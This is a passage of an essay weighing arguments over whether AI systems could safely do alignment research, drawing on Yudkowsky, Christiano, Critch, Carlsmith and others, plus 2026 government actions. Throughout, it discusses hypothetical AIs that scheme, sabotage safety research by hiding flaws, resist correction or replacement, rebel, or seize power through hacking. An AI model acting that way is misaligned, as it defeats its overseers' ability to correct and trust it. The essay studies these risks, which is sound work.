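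Barnett and Gillen list the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem among projects on the scale they have in mind, but that example now counts against them. As Williams reported, a mathematician working with Claude has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, and people can still switch Claude off. Barnett and Gillen could answer that a person took part, or that mathematics lacks the variety of obstacles found in curing cancer. Both answers are reasonable, but they make the danger depend more on the kind of obstacle than on the size of the project. Their argument would then apply to alignment research only if that research resembles curing cancer more than mathematics.

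### The dilemma in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares make this case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The critical review *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* reports that they divide superalignment into a weak version, where AI only helps people understand whether an AI is aligned, and a strong version, where AI does all the alignment work. They agree that a fairly unintelligent AI could help with interpretability, the study of the inner workings of AI systems. But they say that reading part of an AI's mind isn't a plan for aligning it, just as studying the inside of atoms isn't a plan for building a reactor that won't melt down.

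The book argues against the strong version on the grounds that a merely human-level AI couldn't solve alignment, and would say so if it was honest. Solving it would take an AI that exceeds humanity's geniuses, which nobody should build or trust before alignment is solved. The book's online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, defends this high bar by arguing that people who work on the problem directly tend to conclude that they need to understand far more about intelligence and how to craft it. It says scientists have made only a little progress on that in seventy years, and that an AI able to do it would be smart enough to be strategic and deceptive.

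The reviewer complains that the book asserts an impossibility without much argument. He or she thinks researchers already roughly know well over half of the basic ideas that safety needs, and mostly lack the evidence to choose between them. On that view, a useful AI would be superhuman at predicting which approach will work but have little drive to do anything else. The reviewer compares the problem to raising an army that won't stage a coup. Tests give fairly good evidence that soldiers will usually obey civilians, but it is hard to know whether they will still obey in an untested situation.

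Much also depends on whether "human-level" describes how good an AI's ideas are or how much work it gets done. Yudkowsky himself counts copying and speeding up fifty researchers as pivotal, which suggests that human-quality thought can be enough when there is plenty of it. He could fairly reply that copies of trusted people start out with human aims, and that a misaligned AI working at that speed would be well above D even if none of its ideas were beyond a person. But then the problem with a human-level AI is that developers can't trust it, and the book's claim that it couldn't do the work needs a separate defence.

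### An AI that studies aims can study its own

Some opponents also argue that an AI doing alignment research would come to understand its own aims. Any set of instructions contains conflicts and gaps, which the AI has to settle as it works. It can't ask its operators about every trade-off, or it would never get anything done. If they tell it to ask only about the important ones, it has to judge which those are, so it needs to be good at understanding and reconciling competing aims. An AI like that, spending the equivalent of years thinking about what AIs want and why, will eventually think about itself. If its aims differ from its developers', it will notice, and it may also notice that doing the job honestly would help them replace or change it.

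These opponents hold the more modest version of the claim. They allow that an AI might be capable enough to solve alignment but not capable enough to rebel. They think developers can't build an AI within that narrow range with the tools they have, and that companies competing for more capable systems would go straight past it.

An AI that notices its aims differ from its developers' could respond in different ways. A commenter on Dickens's essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026) imagines an imperfectly aligned AI that wants to be aligned and treats its faults as bad habits to break. Another replies that such an AI would correct itself towards whatever target its training gave it. By this argument, if developers had aimed it at something slightly different from human flourishing, it would pursue that target more and more accurately and resist anyone who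 tried to change it. Other researchers say that developers could get useful work even from an AI that knows it is misaligned, if they supervise it closely.

### How much each argument supports

The case so far rests on three claims: the research requires an AI above D, an AI that good at the subject will understand its own aims, and developers can't yet give an AI the aims they intend. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* starts from the principle that an AI is dangerous if it can disempower people and has aims that would lead it to do so. On that principle, capability alone doesn't make an AI dangerous, so the case also depends on the third claim.

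The case against delegation depends entirely on the difficulty of giving a very capable AI the aims its developers intended. If developers could do this reliably, the AI could do the research even though it was strong enough to overpower them, and if it examined its own aims, it would find nothing it needed to hide. Delegation would then work even if D ≤ U were true.

Opponents of delegating alignment research expect it to fail because, they argue, anyone who could build a powerful AI with the right aims wouldn't need its help to solve alignment. But this treats alignment as a single problem. Developers might manage to align an AI about as capable as the best human researchers and still need its help to align one far beyond them. Each generation could then align a slightly stronger successor, but errors would accumulate. If alignment has a 98 percent chance of surviving each step, independently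 of the others, the chance that it survives ten steps is about 82 percent, and after 35 steps it is below half. In the book's resources for Chapter 11, Yudkowsky and Soares say that alignment is not all-or-nothing, but that partial alignment is still likely to be catastrophic.

Suppose instead that useful research takes less capability than D. A misaligned AI with only that much capability could not overpower anybody, but if it understood its own position, it could still do harm by withholding its best ideas or putting a hidden flaw into a method that developers would later use on a stronger system. So even if the argument from capability fails, the argument from self-knowledge still gives some reason to worry about sabotage, though not about escape.

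In the reverse case, an AI above D with the wrong aims could be lethal without ever comparing them with anyone else's, so opponents need the claim about self-knowledge least. Only the claim about capability bears directly on whether there is a window.

### Objections that don't require a dangerous AI

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025), Boaz Barak gives a different reason to doubt that a company could develop an expert "AI scientist", use it to solve alignment and then deploy safe AGI. He thinks there will be no pause between those steps, because AI improves unevenly and competing companies in many countries put each improvement to use as it arrives. He expects that by the time a truly superhuman safety researcher exists, people will already rely on AI in places where it could do enormous harm.

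Barak also doubts that there is one brilliant idea for the AI scientist to find. He expects safety to take many overlapping defences, as computer security does, and these take time to put in place. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for verifying data, in 1996. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems still used it in 2020. An AI's discoveries would likewise be of little use to companies that had not built the means to apply them. The AI scientist would also have to browse the web and import other people's software, which would give attackers a way in.

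None of this makes alignment research too dangerous to delegate to AI, and Barak wants AI to do a growing share of it. He objects to leaving safety for a later stage and proposes that companies always devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power to it. A company could create the missing pause by keeping its AI scientist in the laboratory for a year, but unless its competitors waited too, the pause would protect only its own customers.

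Dickens makes a more general complaint in *Alignment Bootstrapping Is Dangerous* (2025). He argues that companies are relying on a method nobody has ever used to solve a problem of unknown difficulty, which they evidently think is too hard to solve themselves, and that failure would kill everyone. He compares them to a NASA that wants to reach the moon before anyone has invented metalworking, and reports good progress because it has moved from maple rockets to oak ones. The best defence he can find for the plan is that some other company would otherwise build superintelligence by even worse methods. He thinks this argument is wrong but can respect it, and he objects that companies don't make it when they publish their plans.

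In a 2026 essay, Dickens grants, for the sake of argument, that alignment is only as hard as inventing the steam engine. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which steam pumps had never needed, and he is said to have crashed it into a wall. Dickens argues that if developers made a similar mistake with superintelligence, nobody would survive to fix it. Even if alignment is easy, developers may not be able to tell whether their AI assistants are solving it, and the more work they hand over, the harder it is to tell. A commenter objects that an "easy" problem in this sense is surely one that people don't have to get right on the first try, so Dickens has reintroduced the difficulty he agreed to set aside. That is fair criticism of the analogy, but it doesn't answer the point about handing work over.

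Delegating alignment research to AIs might make matters worse even if the AIs are honest and competent. Soares argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that most research that helps point an AI at a goal probably also helps build a more capable one, and that the extra capability would arrive far sooner than a solution to alignment. Delegated research could therefore bring stronger systems closer before it produced a way to control them. *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* adds that most companies have shown no interest in spending on alignment, and would go ahead as soon as they could, however careful OpenAI or Anthropic was.

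## The reply that no single decisive act is needed

Yudkowsky puts the usefulness threshold high because he thinks somebody has to stop every other developer. If many people and institutions can share that work, perhaps none of them needs an AI able to overpower the rest, and U could fall below D. The people who argue this way mostly agree with him that misaligned AI could kill everyone, but disagree about what kind of effort would prevent it.

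### Christiano's alternative

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) answered *AGI Ruin* in the month it appeared, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepted much of it, including a good chance that powerful AI will permanently disempower humanity. But he called the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thought no single contribution had to be pivotal, because aligned AI systems could greatly reduce the risk by advancing alignment research, convincingly demonstrating the danger, and using up the "free energy" that a hostile AI might otherwise use to grow explosively.

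Free energy here means opportunities that nobody has taken yet, such as badly secured servers an AI could run on or profitable inventions it could sell. If aligned AIs have already secured the servers and made the inventions, a hostile AI that arrives later has fewer opportunities to exploit. Christiano also expects that before any AI can overpower people with nanotechnology, other AIs will either have killed everyone by more mundane means or have hugely advanced human research. In the second case, a hostile AI would face a much better equipped world than the one in Yudkowsky's examples. Christiano's proposal therefore lowers U by splitting up the job and raises D by using up the free energy.

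Christiano is talking about aligned systems. An AI that secures the world's servers has access to them, and if its aims are wrong, it may use the free energy to grow. His proposal therefore works only if developers can align AIs of moderate ability, or if the AIs doing the work are weak enough for people to stop.

Christiano also objected that many of Yudkowsky's examples require a laboratory to gain overwhelming force and then use it for something limited, such as restricting powerful computers. He pointed out that the same force would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and that states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret, and how strongly governments would respond.

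Christiano doubted that ordinary politics would go well. He described an agreement not to build powerful AI as a kind of coordination that has often failed, even when the stakes were unambiguous and countries had much less to gain by cheating. In 2019 he put the odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge at about even, and the COVID pandemic led him to lower that estimate. But he argued that a policy with a one in ten chance of working, though a poor bet, is better than a pivotal act with a one in a hundred chance, and he thought political success was much more likely than Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's overall chance of survival. He wrote that preferring the pivotal act would require extreme confidence about the details of government, and he saw no sign that Yudkowsky had the knowledge to justify it.

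An engineer who debated the idea with its supporters gave another reason to doubt the secret version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, targeted one known type of machine and probably took the resources of two states, yet the engineer estimated that it destroyed perhaps a tenth of the centrifuges. A pivotal act has to reach nearly every rival. An AI that designed new machines would also need factories and suppliers, and ordinary components alone took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive. In that time, employees would talk and competitors would notice.

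### Pivotal processes

Critch accepts more of Yudkowsky's argument than Christiano does. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he quotes the passage of *AGI Ruin* that denies weak pivotal acts exist, and says he believes it is correct. He agrees that humanity needs to change course, but objects to relying on a single person, institution or AI to bring about the whole change.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI, using electromagnetic pulses, which destroy electronics. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but what Critch calls a pivotal process if several states and companies each built a part and installed it in their own territory. He thinks the process is safer because it happens piece by piece, and more practical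 because it doesn't constantly alarm everybody else, though he doesn't predict that it will succeed.

Critch had explained the alarm two months earlier in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, where he argued that a laboratory does harm merely by planning such an act. A company that intended to use its first AGI to disable its competitors' computers would have to hire people willing to do that, and they would find it hard to cooperate with other institutions or, eventually, to trust each other. Employees would leave and the plan would leak. Competitors would then fear for their property and perhaps their lives, so they would take more risks in a hurry to build AGI first. If the company did build its AGI, it would feel pressure to act before anyone could stop it, whether or not the AGI was ready.

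He traced the plan to a bad inference. He accepted that unsafe AGI could kill everyone and that somebody would probably build it if the world let every project continue. But he thought it didn't follow that the first group with a safe AGI must shut the others down. In his view, that group could show its surprising capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help to regulate the rest. He agreed that humanity should have devices for destroying hardware in an emergency, but objected to AGI companies building them.

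Some readers thought Critch had misjudged his opponents. One replied that "humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that people who favour a pivotal act have usually considered governments and given up on persuading them. Yudkowsky said the emergency devices sounded obviously impossible in real life, and invited Critch to start with something far easier, a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses or bacteria more dangerous to study them.

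He criticized the immune system just as harshly. In the discussion under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AIs would rewrite the world's software until nobody could hack it. If so, one part of the process already needs an AI near or above D. He also asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he talks about burning GPUs to be frank that such things are frightening, whereas a vague proposal only sounds less frightening.

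The complaint about vagueness is fair, and Critch had admitted that his example needed many more details. But Yudkowsky goes too far in suggesting that the example implies a world dictatorship. Countries let foreign inspectors into their nuclear plants under treaties, without a world government forcing them to.

Other participants argued over whether a rogue AI could hack the system. One said that software able to recognise rogue AI would have to take in a lot of data and accept frequent updates, which would leave it open to attack. Another had pointed out that engineers can build computers that are effectively unhackable, with code that nobody can modify and several machines that check each other. Both could be right, because the switch that fires the pulse could be secure even if the software that decides when to fire it is not.

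### Do small contributions add up?

Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomed Critch's idea of pivotal processes but didn't want people to shun the concept of a pivotal act. He argued that AGI destroys the world by default and that various deliberate actions could prevent this. In his view, no smooth process leads to a good future without major actions or events. He thought humanity would die unless somebody used new technology to stop AGI from spreading.

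The participant in that exchange who wanted to drop the term replied that this could mean two things. Bensinger might mean that no gradual path exists, which is a very strong claim, or that one exists but people won't follow it without deliberate effort, which is plausible and compatible with Christiano's view. The participant compared AI to a nuclear power station. A heroic team of firefighters might save one on a bad day, but most of its safety comes from many ordinary precautions that keep one fault from causing another. He also expected developers to want some parts of alignment for commercial reasons, since aligned systems perform better, but he didn't claim that this would be enough.

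In the earlier example, five developers each had a one percent chance of destroying the world each year, so the combined risk was about 5 percent a year and never fell. Suppose instead that many small improvements cut that risk by a fifth each year, to 4 percent, then 3.2 percent, and so on towards zero. The chance of surviving indefinitely is then about 78 percent, although nothing in any single year looks like a pivotal act. But if the improvements stop when the risk reaches 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a century is only about 32 percent, and it keeps falling after that.

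A gradual path can work if the yearly risk keeps falling towards zero. Yudkowsky assumes that chips and algorithms will keep spreading, which is a reason to expect the risk to stop falling, or to rise again as weaker and more careless groups become able to build AGI. At Critch's reminder, he added a note to his 2021 conversation saying that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, because people who think coordination is impossible won't try it. He thought some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world, but he was pessimistic about what would happen after the technology had spread beyond them.

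### Whether good AIs could defend against bad ones

If some developers build aligned AGI, their systems might protect everyone from other developers' unaligned ones. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argued that in many scenarios the aligned systems would fail to do this, even if they were powerful and good.

His first reason was that attack may be easier than defence. If a hostile AGI released an engineered disease, for example, a friendly one would have to protect everybody, and a cure found a month later would be too late for many people. The friendly AGI may also lack resources or people's trust. A government that isn't sure an AGI is aligned is unlikely to let it run the army or inspect private computers, however useful that would be for defence. So somebody has to prevent hostile AGIs from being built.

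Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He thought the only feasible options might be extreme ones, such as forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, defending the world with friendly AGIs that would not accept correction from people, or building defences on an enormous scale. Under the second option, nobody could correct a mistake the developers had made about the AGIs' aims.

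This objection is a more serious challenge to Christiano than the complaint about vagueness, because it implies failure even if his AIs are aligned. Its strength depends on how large the attacker's advantage is. If aligned AIs are far more numerous and have already used up most of the free energy, they might win even though each attack takes fewer resources than the defence against it. A group of states, rather than a single laboratory, could also forcibly prevent AGI using inspectors and police. That would be both one of Byrnes's extreme measures and one of Critch's pivotal processes.

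### Five weaker measures

The table lists some measures people have suggested instead of a pivotal act. The judgements in the middle columns are rough, since nobody has measured U for any of them.

| Measure | AI capability needed | Would it stop a determined rival? | Who proposes or doubts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public persuasion | Ordinary writing ability for honest argument; far more to beat equally able opponents | No, unless it leads to enforced rules | Ngo suggested compelling arguments; Yudkowsky doubts them |
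| Demonstrating danger | Enough to show a dangerous ability under controlled conditions | No, unless governments act on it | Christiano and Critch propose it; Yudkowsky doubts governments would do enough |
| Hardening software | Finding and repairing flaws faster than attackers can use them | No, but it makes theft and escape harder | Critch includes it in his immune system; Byrnes doubts it is enough |
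| Human augmentation | Unknown; perhaps advanced biology | Not by itself | Yudkowsky hopes for it during a halt |
| Enforced limits on chips or training | None to begin; perhaps some to monitor compliance | Yes, wherever the enforcing states have control | MIRI's leaders want a halt; Christiano thinks it difficult; Yudkowsky called monitoring every project infeasible |

Four of the five would not stop a determined rival on their own. That supports Yudkowsky's claim about any one of them, but it doesn't settle whether they would work in combination. Demonstrations could persuade a government to impose limits, and limits could buy time for augmentation or alignment research, while better security could keep a rival from stealing the most capable models.

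Demonstrations may also happen by accident. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that an AI that expects its developers to replace it within months might have to rebel as soon as it had any chance of winning. Such an AI would often fail, and its failure would be more convincing than a laboratory test. This argument assumes that people notice the attempt, and that the first serious attempt comes from an AI still below D.

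Defenders who harden software have to find every flaw, while an attacker needs to find only one, and installing a repair takes longer than launching an attack. PauseAI's *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* makes both points, but also notes that most people are on the defenders' side. Even if machine-checked proofs can make some software secure, that software protects only the people who install it. A rival could still build a dangerous AI on its own computers without breaking into anyone else's.

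Human augmentation is slow. A treatment that worked only on embryos would take about twenty years to produce its first researcher, so it would need a long halt in AI development.

The remaining measure, limits on chips or training, is the only one in the table that acts directly on the rival. MIRI was planning to build a minimal AGI in 2017 but now argues for such limits, and its Malo Bourgon was the guest on Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). The obstacle is verification, because nothing reveals a new training method the way distant instruments can detect a nuclear test. Inspectors could count large data centres, though the limit would have to tighten as better algorithms got more out of fewer chips. Governments can also begin without any AI, so Yudkowsky's question of why people haven't already done what they can do now is most awkward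 for this measure.

### The forced withdrawal of two models

The United States government gave a partial answer on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's most powerful models. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, in or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

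The concern was hacking. Tech Policy Press reported that an Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that might let criminals use Fable 5 for cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassey, told officials about it. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak also worked on models that had been on sale for months. The department eased its restrictions on Mythos after two weeks and lifted the rest on June 30. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

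Officials withdrew a technology from the whole world with a letter and without using a powerful AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments are helpless against developers unless they have superhuman help. The episode also gives some support to Christiano and Critch, because a demonstration by an outsider was enough to make a government act within days or weeks. If Anthropic was right about the older models, though, the officials singled out two models for a weakness that others shared, which suggests that a government that is easily alarmed may still respond to the wrong thing.

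But the order concerned foreign nationals' access to the model and did not require Anthropic to stop training a successor. A misaligned AI could do its damage inside a laboratory before it had any customers. The order also did not restrict Anthropic's competitors, and it lasted less than three weeks. A rescue of the kind Yudkowsky has in mind would have to stop all developers from building such an AI, and keep stopping them.

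Anthropic also obeyed. It is an American company with offices the government can search and executives it can prosecute, so the case is weak evidence about a developer abroad or one that hides. The government could cut off Fable 5 because people used it through Anthropic's servers, so the case is even weaker evidence about a model that people have already downloaded. Khawam notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that make it work, and argues that export controls can then help only at the right chokepoints.

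American law may also impose limits. Commerce had often sent companies such letters about exports of chip technology to China, but the law and policy site Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* said it was unsettled whether a company exports anything when a model answers a foreigner's question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, adds that it is unclear whether weights count as speech protected by the US constitution, but that any licensing system should be designed with those protections anyway.

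The government stayed involved in such decisions. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that in July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, although a White House official said that it does not approve releases. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. In October the administration had still not published its framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. A licensing system could be the start of enforceable limits on dangerous AI, or equally a way for one country to keep the best models for itself.

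People in other countries noticed that second possibility. Manthorpe wrote in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that the decision to cut off Fable caused a major panic among AI thinkers outside the United States, who were urging their governments to act. Christiano had predicted that states would treat a laboratory with overwhelming power as a threat to their existence, but here a temporary and apparently lawful restriction by an established government was enough to frighten people in friendly countries.

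### The Manchester Compact

When Manthorpe wrote, Andy Burnham was about to become Britain's prime minister, and AI was not a priority for him. By November 30 he was telling a committee of MPs that the world was nearing a dangerous tipping point, at which AI might improve itself with little or no human direction. A cyberattack had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI. He had also received a warning from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

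Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept out of the reach of bad actors.

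None of this is binding yet. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. As announced, the Compact sets no limit on chips or training, and the government has not said what would happen to a country or company that refused to take part. Nobody knows how to guarantee the first aim, either. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter to Burnham in which the institute's leaders say there is no known way to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Governments can require a company to keep an off-switch and let inspectors in, but requiring it to build an aligned AI would not ensure that it could.

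The timetable is slow as well. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, reports that Burnham will host the G20 summit in Manchester next November, though he thinks the schedule could change dramatically. At the pace Barak assumed in 2025, the window in the earlier example lasts a year, so an agreement signed at the summit might come too late to use it unless governments slowed development in the meantime.

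Still, Burnham had not treated AI as a priority a few months earlier. A cyberattack and a letter from the British government's own experts seem to have been enough to change that, and no AI had to outmanoeuvre the government. Bensinger and Yudkowsky could reply that changing a prime minister's agenda does not show that anyone can stop a laboratory in a country that never signs. The American order is better evidence that a state can stop a developer, and the British proposal is better evidence that governments may want to do so together. As of December 2026, no government had shown that it could stop a determined developer beyond its reach.

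## The reply that enough useful work lies below the danger threshold

A treaty or an export order can delay dangerous AI, but somebody still has to use the delay to make AI safe. Several researchers think AI systems that people can still stop could do much of that work, but they disagree about how much. Some hope such systems could do most alignment research, while others expect them only to help people align a stronger system, which would then take over the research.

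### Understanding before power

In September 2021, Ngo summed up his side of the debate with Yudkowsky by predicting that AIs would probably become far better than people at understanding the world, and at jobs like alignment research, before they became far better at seeking power. Seeking power takes more of what he called agency, which roughly means having large-scale motives and being able to pursue them for a long time.

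Ngo argued that human brains evolved to compete and not to do science. He also argued that genes pass on very little knowledge, so each child has to relearn almost everything its parents knew, and evolution favoured minds that could pick up any skill from scratch. Developers train neural networks under neither pressure. Ngo's example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which knew a lot and could reason a little but became less coherent over longer stretches.

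Yudkowsky accepted the point about genes. But he thought GPT-3 lacked agency only because it had memorised many shallow patterns, and that such a system would not simply grow into a general intelligence. In his view, real intelligence ties understanding and agency together.

In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, Ngo pointed out that programs had mastered chess, Go, the video game StarCraft and the prediction of protein shapes while remaining far less general than people had expected such programs to be. He expected this to continue until AIs had surpassed people at proving theorems, programming, many office jobs and many kinds of science. Yudkowsky was willing to concede this for proving theorems but not for designing nanomachines.

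Ngo also thought the most dangerous kind of training would come late. He put most of his probability of catastrophe on AIs that learn mainly through open-ended reinforcement learning, in which a system acts in a rich environment and gets rewards for its results. He expected this to take time because feedback on long real-world projects arrives slowly and good artificial environments would be hard to build. Yudkowsky disagreed that the environments would be hard to build, because setting a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving one.

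Ngo's forecast about theorems has held up well, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported is the clearest example. But his evidence about agency is outdated. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that the newest models can use computers on their own, which GPT-3 could not do. An AI that can run a long programming job may still be far from able to overthrow anybody, so Ngo could be right about the order in which these abilities arrive. However, agency is commercially valuable, so companies have no reason to leave it until last.

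### Precautions that only have to work for a while

In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Shah argued that precautions can raise D without solving alignment. His optimism rests more on this than on the order in which abilities arrive. The precautions he mentioned include having an AI state plans without carrying them out, constraining its reasoning, and giving it aims that concern the plan itself, such as deferring to a user.

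Suppose that, on an invented scale of capability, an unguarded AI becomes dangerous at 60 and useful enough at 80. A precaution that fails at 90 would not contain a superintelligence at 500, but it would let people safely use an AI between 80 and 90. Critics of a precaution often show that a sufficiently clever AI would defeat it. Shah can agree, because he only needs the precaution to work until the AI is useful enough.

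Shah also expected AI to improve through rules of thumb that gradually become less shallow, whereas he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change between a collection of such rules and a system that really plans. A precaution will probably show problems before it fails completely if Shah is right, but it may work in every test and then fail suddenly if Yudkowsky is.

Ngo corrected Shah's account of him in two ways. First, he meant any system that falls short of a world-destroying combination of intelligence and agency, not only narrow AI. People, for example, are general intelligences and can't destroy the world. Second, he rejected the idea that such a system would be safe because people would refuse to carry out its destructive plans. He wrote that plenty of people would be willing to use a narrow AI in ways that could destroy the world. Raising D does little to prevent this kind of misuse,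 even though it protects people from the AI itself.

### Help that arrives before the danger

Christiano made the claim about the two thresholds most directly. In the seventh disagreement of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he wrote that Yudkowsky is probably wrong about how useful AI will become, including for alignment, before it is catastrophically dangerous. He expected AIs to start making small contributions, such as suggesting ideas, noticing problems and proposing fixes, well before they could double the pace of AI research. By the time they could double it, he thought, they could also greatly speed up alignment research.

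Christiano expects AIs to improve AI the way people do, through ordinary research and development, and to get better at it gradually. He doubts that there will be a moment when an AI becomes clever enough to improve itself and quickly escapes human control before it has helped anybody.

Christiano also expects the first AIs that transform technology to train on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects that initially involve many people. Barnett and Gillen argue that a very hard task requires an AI that can find its own way around every obstacle. If Christiano is right, no single AI has to carry out the whole plan, although the project as a whole still has to overcome the obstacles.

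Christiano grants that none of this makes the problem go away, because if people can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious why AIs would. He thinks nobody knows how hard alignment is, since society has spent very little effort on it. His argument gives a reason to expect help from AIs before disaster, but it doesn't show that the help will be enough.

### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AIs do AI research, which produces more capable AIs, which do the research faster. Left alone, this loop soon produces systems that nobody can control. In the safety loop, people use AIs they can safely run to get better at handling AI, which lets them safely run and use more capable ones. Carlsmith wants the safety loop either to outpace the capabilities loop or to restrain it.

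AIs could do alignment research, design better tests of how dangerous a model is, secure the world's software and watch for rogue systems. They could also help governments restrain AI development, for example by finding deals that both sides would accept or developing ways to carry out inspections without exposing trade secrets. Carlsmith argues that if developers use AI to advance capabilities while safety researchers refuse to use it, safety will fall further behind. He therefore places a heavy burden of proof on anyone who wants to rely on human labour alone.

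Some strategies are based on his "sweet spot", the range in which AIs can help a great deal but cannot take over. Developers reach the sweet spot, or create it with better precautions, and stay there as long as possible. While there, they get the AIs to apply their full abilities to an enormous amount of safety work, and hope that things are a lot better afterward.

Staying below the danger threshold may be the hardest part, because companies would have to stop improving AI just when AI had become good at improving itself. Clark reports that chief scientists and co-founders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are among the signatories of a statement asking the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The request implies that those tools don't exist yet.

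If developers go on to build superintelligence, Carlsmith expects that they will eventually have to leave the sweet spot. They then enter what he calls the "spicy zone", where AIs could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. AIs can still help with safety there, but only if developers have already made enough progress on shaping the AIs' aims. The danger in this zone is greater if the AIs have many easy ways to take over, or if a few of them could do it without the rest. Carlsmith thinks people who argue about AI risk too often discuss only the extreme case.

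Carlsmith takes three objections to the whole approach most seriously. People may be unable to tell whether an AI's safety work is any good. AIs that want power may sabotage safety research while doing capabilities research properly. And AIs capable enough to help may already be able to take over, which is the claim that D ≤ U. The first two would undermine the approach even if U were below D. He also worries that AIs will learn to do capabilities research much earlier than safety research, that there will be too little time, and that companies won't spend enough.

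John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, complained in the comments that these categories sort the objections people make rather than the problems future AIs will pose. Carlsmith agreed that this was a risk. Wentworth also pointed out that a company that did everything right may be able to safely run a far more capable AI than it could in practice. He doubted that any company of more than about ten people would ever do everything right in a new field. So even if an ideal company could safely run an AI useful enough to change the world's course, real companies may not be able to.

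### An easier target than superintelligence

Carlsmith applies the idea to alignment research in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He uses Jan Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

An aligned superintelligence would meet this description, so building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP and let it help. But people might be able to build only the MVP, and need its help to align a superintelligence. Carlsmith used to ask how hard it would be for people to solve the whole problem themselves, and now thinks that was the wrong question.

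The logic is sound, but it doesn't show how much easier the MVP would be. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky could say that the MVP involves nearly all the difficulty. Carlsmith doubts this because he expects superintelligence to bring problems of its own.

He also expects any AI that could cause a loss of control to be able to do alignment research at the level of top experts, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. If so, somebody will probably have a capable enough research assistant for some time before anyone loses control. That would put U below D for this job, at least in terms of ability. But a rogue AI might not need that ability at first. It could seize power through hacking or persuasion and learn to do the research afterwards, with all the world's computers at its disposal.

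Carlsmith would start with empirical alignment research, which people can judge by experiment, like ordinary science. He is less confident about conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing. He hopes automated experimenters will develop ways of deciding when to trust an AI's conceptual work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 critique of such plans, describes one that starts similarly, by building agents to write code, run experiments and design tests, and by confirming that the agents are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Anthropic considers automation comparatively safe where researchers can use an objective benchmark to tell whether a fix works.

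Scheming would make everything harder. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the first AIs able to do this research won't scheme, and thinks researchers may be able to detect or prevent scheming if it does arise. Some researchers expect to get useful work even from misaligned systems under supervision, but Carlsmith says this should scare people and that developers should treat it as a temporary measure at most.

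He also worries about less dramatic failures. Alignment is a young field with few examples of good work for an AI to learn from. Companies may not make the tedious effort to adapt their models to alignment work, or may not give it enough computing power. He says he has no fancy answer, and that somebody simply has to do the work and make the time.

### Handing over just above the line

Some opponents of delegation say there is no AI clever enough to solve alignment but too weak to rebel. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, partly agrees. He doesn't claim that people can fully automate safety research with AIs too weak to take over. If people let AIs run the research and make the decisions, he says, those AIs could take over almost by definition. The danger threshold depends on the precautions people take, and they give up most of those precautions when they hand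 over control.

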